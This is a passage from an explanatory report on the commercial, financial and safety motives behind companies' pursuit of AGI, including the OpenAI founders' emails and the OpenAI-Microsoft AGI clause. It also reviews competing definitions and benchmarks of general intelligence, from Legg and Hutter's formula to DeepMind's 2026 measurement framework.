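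A sceptic might object that an organisation that makes benchmarks will always find another gap between AI and people. The foundation more or less accepts this, describing the gap as a moving target that requires new versions. Its first benchmark lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before a model came close to the maximum score.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September the foundation said it was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Both would be harder to score than a game. In ARC-AGI-3, testers can see whether a player has finished a level and count the moves, but judges may disagree about whether an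 idea is new or any good.

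## Why do companies pursue general AI alongside commercial work?

Companies paid for most of the game results described so far, but hardly any of the agents became products. Google never sold an Atari-playing agent, and OpenAI retired its Dota 2 system soon after the public played against it. Both companies presented the games as steps towards general AI, a goal that is expensive to pursue and may earn nothing for years.

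Founders of companies that pursue general AI usually cite the good it could do, or the danger of a careless rival building it first. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, made many of its founders' emails public, so outsiders can now check some of these stated reasons against what the founders wrote in private. In the emails, the founders also worry about hiring, fundraising and their own wealth.

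### What AGI projects say they want

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice surveyed the projects that are trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. Academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, while corporate projects tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects, ranging from one person's hobby to DeepMind and OpenAI.

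The second survey drew on project websites, publications and press articles, and recorded a goal only if the project or someone on its team had stated it. A project could have several goals. The second survey also searched more widely than Baum's first, and found 25 projects that had been active in 2017 but were missing from it.

| Stated goal | Baum's 45 projects | All 70 known to be active in 2017 | 72 active in 2020 |
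|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Benefit enhanced humans or machines | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Make a profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| No goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Benefiting humanity seems to have overtaken knowledge as the most common goal, but most of that change came from the wider search, which found many small private companies. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, and they differ little. Knowledge is still mainly an academic goal. It was a goal of 12 of the 15 academic projects, while benefiting humanity was a goal of 26 of the 45 corporate ones.

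Only three projects, including Curious AI, said that profit was a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that this count may well be too low, since 45 projects belonged to profit-making companies. Some companies were already marketing AGI as a business product without saying they sought profit. Three others, including Vicarious, which built the Schema Network, explicitly rejected profit as a goal.

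The survey is better evidence of what projects consider respectable to say than of what drives them. It also gives a hobby project the same weight as DeepMind, though the largest teams were more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Its categories cover only what the AGI would be for, so they would have missed a company's reasons for wanting to be the one that builds it, such as fear of a rival or the need to attract staff. The data also predate ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI employees.

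### DeepMind before and after Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. The company's stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which puts scientific curiosity first and public benefit second. It had very little to sell, but by the end of 2013 it had DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels. Google bought the company in early 2014 for a reported £400 million.

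When Google bought DeepMind, it acquired a research team and a promising method rather than a business. DeepMind gained access to computing power that a company without customers could not have bought. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated in a July 2017 email to the other founders that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 graphics processors and had rented 5,000 more for AlphaGo from Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. These figures are a competitor's guesses, but they give an idea of what AlphaGo cost.

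DeepMind's work soon reflected its parent company's interests. A year after Google bought DeepMind, Kumaran and Hassabis connected DQN with a future Google app that could plan a holiday. DeepMind later used machine learning to cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres, and its speech research gave Google's voice assistant a more natural voice. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and the combined laboratory builds Gemini, the model used in many Google products.

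DeepMind continued its scientific research after it was sold to Google, whose main business is advertising, and went on to produce AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold. But its largest project is now a commercial model that competes with ChatGPT and Claude, and a laboratory without a parent company would probably not have made quite the same choice.

John Carmack's Keen Technologies looks much more like DeepMind before the sale. Carmack co-created the video game Doom and later led technology at the virtual-reality headset company Oculus. He founded Keen in 2022 to work on AGI, with $20 million from investors. He said at the time that he could have paid all of it himself, but that spending other people's money would make him more disciplined. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, became a partner in the research the following year.

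Keen has a small team, sells almost nothing and works on Atari games. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated an agent that watches a real console through a camera and moves a real joystick with motors. Research like this is cheap enough to continue without customers. Keen therefore shows that a company can pursue AGI without also running a commercial business. It is weaker evidence that a company can reach AGI this way, because it has so far published work on Atari rather than a system with broad abilities. Its investors presumably still hope for a return.

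### The fear that someone else will build it

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that December. According to Fortune (2023), Musk saw it as a counterweight to Google's power in AI.

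Musk was worried about DeepMind in particular. The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes an email in which he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the position of chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, replied that this would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they all feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and wrote that it would be a bad idea to let Musk do the same. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

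After he left, OpenAI published its Charter, which ties this fear to a wish for safety. OpenAI's mission, according to the Charter, is to ensure that AGI, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. OpenAI is concerned that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If another careful project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping, typically when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, because campaigning for safety would not be enough.

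Anthropic makes a similar argument. Its mission is to help the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI, and it describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

The weakness of this reasoning is that anyone who trusts themselves more than their competitors can use it. Fear of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and people who had fallen out with OpenAI then founded Anthropic and xAI, so a motive that was supposed to make AI development safer also added competitors. Whether that made AI development more dangerous depends on how much competition speeds it up. Another careful developer probably helps if general AI would arrive at about the same time anyway, but if each new company brings it forward, there is less time to make it safe.

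Fitzgerald and colleagues noted in 2020 that DeepMind and OpenAI were also working together on safety research, but could identify only 18 of the 72 projects as active on safety and found no position on it for 38.

### A Dota match as the "triggering event"

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a selection of the founders' emails to support its side of the lawsuit. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome when it chose them, but the founders wrote them years before it began. The emails give an unusually direct view of how a game result fitted into a company's plans.

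In June 2017 Sutskever reported that every Dota 2 experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores, although the team was working only on the one-on-one version. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger, and he wanted ten times as many graphics processors within two months. In the same update he admitted that work on "rapid learning of new games", the project closest to what ARC-AGI-3 would test nine years later, was not where the team wanted it to be.

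A month later he set out what he called the business of building AGI. OpenAI would need to produce the best AI results each year, go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, more than triple its staff by 2020 and secure a large advantage in hardware. The new processors would cost about $12 million, and he thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He expected OpenAI's funding needs to grow in step with its results.

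On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at one-against-one Dota 2. Musk wrote that evening: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

OpenAI presents the email as proof that Musk wanted a for-profit company, though the email does not specify what step he meant. The founders had already agreed in July that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, so the win probably determined the timing rather than the plan. Still, the video game win helped start the talks about who would own general AI.

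Brockman also used game results to argue for funding. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI had a credible path to AGI through self-play, and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. He said that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that there was some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a very large one for investing in it. The game results were real but narrow evidence, since neither system could do anything outside its own game.

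### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Researchers with the right skills were scarce in 2015, and the largest companies could outbid a nonprofit. Musk wrote to Altman a few days before OpenAI's launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. An early draft of the announcement described the pay as low compared with other offers but expressed confidence in the goal and the structure.

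OpenAI's founders learned almost at once that they could not rely on their mission alone to recruit and keep researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI soon gave the founding staff an extra $100,000 each. In early 2016 it was trying to hire a Google researcher who earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year, while its standard offer was $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus.

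Even OpenAI's promise of openness was partly a way to hire people. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that it would make sense to share less of the science as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Impressive results could also help with hiring. Musk wrote a month later that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that important researchers elsewhere would take notice.

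A mission can attract people for less money only if they believe in it, so a company has a practical reason to mean what it says, or at least to appear to. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground, and that to keep it, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit. Fourteen months later, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns.

### How products pay for research and change it

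OpenAI at first tried to raise money without selling anything to the public. Willison (2026) recalls in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that in 2019 the company acknowledged that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but objected that building one "would mean changing our focus". It decided instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising it.

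A few months earlier, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI would consider the kind of reinforcement learning it used for Dota finished after one last tournament. Work on language was moving fast, and he hoped to have a good dialogue program within a year. It took longer, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and the change of focus it had wanted to avoid followed. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and, as of March, revenue of $2 billion a month, some of it from advertisements in ChatGPT.

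OpenAI's costs have grown quickly. In 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wanted 5,000 graphics processors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000, each far more powerful than those of 2017. The company has raised more than $185 billion and is still not close to making a profit. According to the Los Angeles Times, it will reportedly use up more than $100 billion by 2029.

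Customers influence which research gets done. When Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, became a great commercial success, OpenAI closed or postponed several other projects to keep up and concentrated on Codex, its own coding agent. Critics have this sort of decision in mind when they say that products distract companies from AGI.

But coding agents are also useful for building AI. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan to create an automated AI researcher and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". According to Raymond's Japanese report on the plan, *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」* (2026), the company expects AI to be doing a considerable share of its research by March 2028. Improving Codex helps OpenAI automate its research and also brings in subscriptions.

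Fitzgerald and colleagues called this a synergy between profit and research, in which long-term work on AGI also brings short-term profit. They found only hints of it in 2020, but it is now the best explanation of why companies can pursue general AI and commercial work together, because for language models the two have largely become the same work. Agents that play Dota or Atari games have no comparable market. Leading companies now use games mainly to test and demonstrate models built for other purposes, while small groups such as Keen can still centre their research on games.

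### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also included a condition about AGI. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's computing and received rights to its technology in return, but those rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The condition followed from the nonprofit's mission, since technology meant to benefit everyone should not belong to one company. It was difficult to apply because it required deciding when AGI had arrived.

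| Period | What AGI would change | How the parties would know |
|---|---|---|
| Early terms | Microsoft's commercial rights would end | OpenAI's board would decide |
| 2023 agreement | The same | OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it |
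| April 2026 | Nothing | No test needed |

The $100 billion figure comes from a report in The Information, which Willison quotes. It replaced the Charter's broad definition with a financial test that could be audited and that no game result could satisfy. The test had little to do with intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product with enough customers, while a very general system might earn less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

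Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the secrecy of the agreement and the money at stake made a legal dispute almost inevitable. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny that AGI had been reached. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes Microsoft's risk of losing access to the technology as soon as OpenAI declared AGI.

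The October 2025 agreement removed most of that risk. According to Microsoft (2025), it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The panel never had to make a ruling. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which it described as much larger than the biggest training systems of the time.

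In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement again. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman confirmed it in September, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account of his answer, which was that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

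This makes his welcome to the "AGI era" at the same briefing harder to interpret. Declaring AGI no longer frees OpenAI from any obligation, so the company has lost its most obvious reason to declare it too early. But the panel that would have checked the claim is also gone, so the company can use the term without anyone having to agree on what it means.

### A goal that brings in money

Critics think the term AGI is itself valuable to companies. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, calls it a marketing term. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that OpenAI spoke of the AGI era while preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing, and OpenAI followed a week later. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times, the listings are meant to raise billions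 of dollars for projects to build AGI.

Besides 72 real AGI projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 39 that used words such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" in their profiles but showed little or no sign of working on AGI. Some of these may have been working in private. The researchers thought others might be using the words to attract attention, and that AGI could be "a valuable brand" even for companies that were not building it.

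The companies reply that the money is a means to the goal. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its chair, Bret Taylor, argued that both the business and the nonprofit foundation would advance the mission (Fortune, 2025). In Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, Altman describes a race "to deliver the best technology and build the best business" and treats the listing as just a way to raise money.

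The critics are right that the goal of building AGI attracts money, and Brockman's 2018 email about investors is better evidence of this than anything an outsider could offer. But the goal could still be sincere, since a founder who really wanted to build AGI would need the same billions and would tell investors much the same thing. OpenAI's spending is consistent with sincerity, because a company interested only in profit could have stopped training ever larger models and lived on ChatGPT's revenue. It is also consistent with an ordinary attempt to beat competitors to a very large market, where a company that fell behind would quickly lose its customers.

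### Comparing motives with conduct

The best-documented evidence of personal motives comes from the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer then read from Brockman's private 2017 journal, which included the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In another entry, which Local News Matters quotes, Brockman predicted that Musk could correctly complain that the others had not been honest with him about wanting a profit-making company without him.

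Musk's lawyers presented Brockman's journal as evidence that the founders cared more about wealth than about AI. The journal does show that Brockman was thinking about money, but he and Sutskever had admitted something similar to Musk at the time. In the same email in which they objected to his control, they wrote that they had been wrong to let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Someone with a chance to get rich and to affect what happens to the world can care about both, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

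OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, so neither side can cite the verdict as proof of what the founders intended.

A company's promises are easier to check than its intentions, and OpenAI has changed several of its promises. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a cap on investors' returns would remove the incentive to "capture value without bound", and that its nonprofit could override the interests of the business. The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, while the nonprofit kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of the plan, objected that the founders had chosen a nonprofit because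 they thought the public would suffer if a company with a profit motive developed AGI.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had also changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the most recent version no longer mentioned safety. The company says it still plans to pursue its mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI. According to Index.vn (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in its 2018 Charter, and reverse its earlier approach to competing with other laboratories.

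These changes are good evidence that commercial pressure has weakened particular commitments. They are weaker evidence about what the founders wanted in 2015, because sincere founders who ran out of money might also have restructured the company. Stated motives are most useful when they include a commitment specific enough that outsiders could tell if the company broke it, such as the Charter's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI. A general wish to benefit humanity is less useful because it is compatible with almost anything a company might do.

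A company's motives also reveal little about whether a particular result is genuine. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to publicize its most flattering score, and OpenAI advertised only the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. That is a good reason to look for the lower score, but ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so both scores are genuine whatever OpenAI's motives.

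## What would count as general AI?

OpenAI's Charter gives one of several definitions of AGI, and the same game result can be strong evidence under one definition and irrelevant under another. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article about military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant AI that rivals the human brain and could work in almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. From 2001, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, popularised the term among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

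That description doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later definitions specify them in different ways, and they also differ on whether it matters how a system acquired its abilities.

### A formula for general ability

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions from psychology and AI and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

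Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the universal intelligence of an agent, π. The sum covers every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The other terms are:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
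- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

If the shortest description of one environment is 10 bits long and that of another is 20 bits, their weights are 1/1,024 and about 1/1,000,000. An agent that collects a tenth of the reward in the simpler environment adds about 100 times as much to its score as it would with a perfect result in the other.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for making the simpler guess.

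This definition favours testing on many games because no single game can add more than its own weight to the total. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, whose expected reward is very high in chess but low almost everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. They argue that a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

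An Atari benchmark is a rough version of the same idea, with 57 environments instead of infinitely many. Agent57's learning program fits the formula fairly well, because it used the same settings in every game and had to discover what earned points. Its slow learning would lower its score, though. Total reward is capped at 1, so rewards must eventually shrink, and an agent that needs billions of frames to learn may have little left to earn.

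Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for every one. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs, using each as an environment and weighting the results by the programs' length. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that a practical test is not straightforward to build. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, though Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

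A more basic objection is to how the formula weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler ones more weight. Holding a conversation or running a household would count for almost nothing, because either would take a very long program to describe. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs. The formula is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do what people do, though the objection doesn't undermine its central point that breadth counts for more than excellence at one thing.

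### Why practice can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that we can learn little about a system's intelligence from a high score until we know how the system achieved it. Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited practice.

He illustrated the second method with a program that stores game situations in a huge table, each with a good action beside it. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one and takes the action stored with it. A video game can generate as many situations as the developers want, so with a big enough table this program could play any video game well, but the table for one game would be no use in another.

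Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to account for the range of tasks, the knowledge the system started with, its experience of the tasks, and how much they differ from what it has met before. By this standard, OpenAI Five's victory over the world champions at Dota 2 is weak evidence of intelligence, because it followed 45,000 years of play. EfficientZero's Atari scores are less impressive but better evidence, because it had only two hours with each game.

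Skill at chess is a sign of broader ability in a person, but a chess program may have needed no such ability, because its programmers did the learning. AI researchers often complain that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds, but Chollet thinks those who do are confusing the engineers' intelligence with the machine's.

Chollet's standard requires tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers can solve the tasks themselves and write the solutions into a program, as one researcher did in the 1960s with geometric puzzles from human intelligence tests. ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea but counts only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's definition also includes any training on similar puzzles.

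*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. For example, a retired surgeon who now learns slowly may still know a great deal that we would want a general AI to know.

### Performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, take almost the opposite approach to Chollet. They think a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, partly because language models have succeeded without learning as people do. They rate a system's performance against that of people who have the relevant skill, and classify its breadth as narrow or general.

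| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
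| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

"Levels of AGI," a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, rates a general system by the level of performance it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It treats "Competent AGI" as the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The AI models of late 2026 would rank higher than ChatGPT did in 2023, but the paper does not specify what share of tasks a system must pass or provide a test for determining its level.

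The table is useful for judging game results because it separates performance from generality, which headlines tend to combine. AlphaZero is four levels above the ChatGPT of 2023 in performance, but it is in the narrow column. The move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero was progress within that column, and no improvement in AlphaZero's chess could have moved it into the general one.

But the division into narrow and general is too coarse to show progress in breadth. An agent that plays one Atari game and one that plays 57 would both be narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. That scale could show a gain from Atari to unfamiliar puzzle games that the table does not.

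### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Professional chess and Dota 2 are a tiny part of the economy, so no game score counts directly under this definition. At most, a score could count as evidence for a method that later does other work, which is how OpenAI said it would judge its Dota 2 project.

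Morris and colleagues like that this definition concerns results and suggests something to measure. They place its threshold at "Virtuoso AGI", two levels above most other definitions. But they point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. A definition based on economic value also seems to require companies to deploy the system, which law or public opinion might prevent even if the system were capable. The profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft once wrote into their contract had an extreme form of this weakness.

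A company might automate much paid work with a system that cannot learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. Whether that system would count as general AI depends on whether one cares more about its economic effect or its resemblance to human ability. Game results are relevant mainly to the second.

### Scores for separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It assesses these abilities with tests adapted from ones designed for people. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

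| Ability, each worth 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
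| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two scores. The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 therefore have no official total, and the 57% score no longer describes the best AI.

An unfamiliar game mostly tests on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning and inferring unstated rules from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 of the 10 points for that ability, so a perfect score would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%. An Atari score would count for even less, since an agent trained on Breakout cannot take most of the tests.

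The total can also mislead by hiding an extreme weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues similarly that a person's abilities depend on one another, so an extreme weakness in one usually causes serious difficulty overall. It compares different ways of averaging the ten results. A geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 0% because it scored zero for storing memories. Average Atari scores can also hide extreme weaknesses.

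A different objection follows from Chollet's 2019 argument that tests of acquired abilities such as reading and writing measure what a system has learned, when a test of generality should measure how well it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by describing kinds of task instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep using new ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits their approach with naming exactly whom the AI has to match, but finds it unclear whether a system should pass if it succeeds only when a person prompts it at each step.

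### Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offer a plan for the test that the levels paper lacked. Legg is again among the researchers. They list eight basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The plan has three stages:

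1. Testers give the system many tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent check.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each ability.

The resulting profile has ten values and no total, which avoids the averaging problem. A system below the human median on even one ability would probably struggle with some things that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each ability. Even scores at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further checks before anyone drew conclusions.

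Under this plan, games would be useful for testing particular abilities, such as learning, planning and problem solving with ARC-AGI-3, or social cognition with Werewolf. Several games together could cover much of the plan's list. They would be less useful for testing knowledge of law or medicine, which the plan counts under memory.

On harnesses, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what customers use and because companies often do not reveal how the parts fit together. By that rule, the higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is the relevant one. Burnell and colleagues admit that this can look like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator, and they recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

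So far this framework is a plan for measurement rather than a set of results. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework in March, Google also launched a Kaggle contest to build the missing tests.

### Can any finite test stand for general ability?

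Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that trying to measure general AI with benchmarks is a mistake. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, such as carrots or things you find on a wall, and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

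They make the same criticism of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers presented both as measures of general ability but assembled them largely from material that was available or that interested their colleagues. Each also reflects a particular place and time. Almost half of the ImageNet pictures in one analysis came from the United States, and GLUE covers only English. Once a benchmark becomes famous, researchers concentrate on improving their scores and companies use the scores in advertising. In 2021 Microsoft called beating the human score on a successor to GLUE an important milestone toward general AI.

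Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a test of general ability. They want benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and other methods for studying broader behaviour, such as analysing a system's errors or removing components one at a time to see what each contributes.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" limits its argument to datasets and excludes AGI and demonstrations of game playing, but much of the argument also applies to games. A set of Atari games is finite and comes from one console and one period, and Agent57's developers did concentrate on the unsolved ones. Choosing the games largely at random weakens the objection that the choice is arbitrary, but the sample still represents only Atari games.

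The best reply comes from Morris and colleagues, who agree that nobody can list every task a general system should manage. They propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. A system falls short if it fails at even one ordinary thing that people can do. If testers keep looking and find only very unusual failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes. Legg and Hutter had already compared this with testing whether a sequence of numbers is random. No finite set of checks can prove randomness, but mathematicians routinely use such checks and improve them when a flawed sequence passes.

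This reply counters the claim that finite tests cannot be evidence of general ability. It does not justify relying on a fixed set of published games, because it depends on people continuing to look for failures in places the developers did not expect. Testers must also decide which failures are unusual enough to ignore, and their choice will reflect their own lives and work, as Raji and colleagues would expect.

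### Tests agreed in advance

If critics can always add a task to the test for general AI, companies may suspect them of doing so to avoid conceding. Critics, in turn, suspect others of weakening the term "AGI" until existing systems qualify. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse others of doing this by equating AGI with high benchmark scores or economically useful work. Both sides could address these suspicions by agreeing on the test before anyone knows the result.

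On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published a bet of this kind. Gary Marcus is a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. They chose ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
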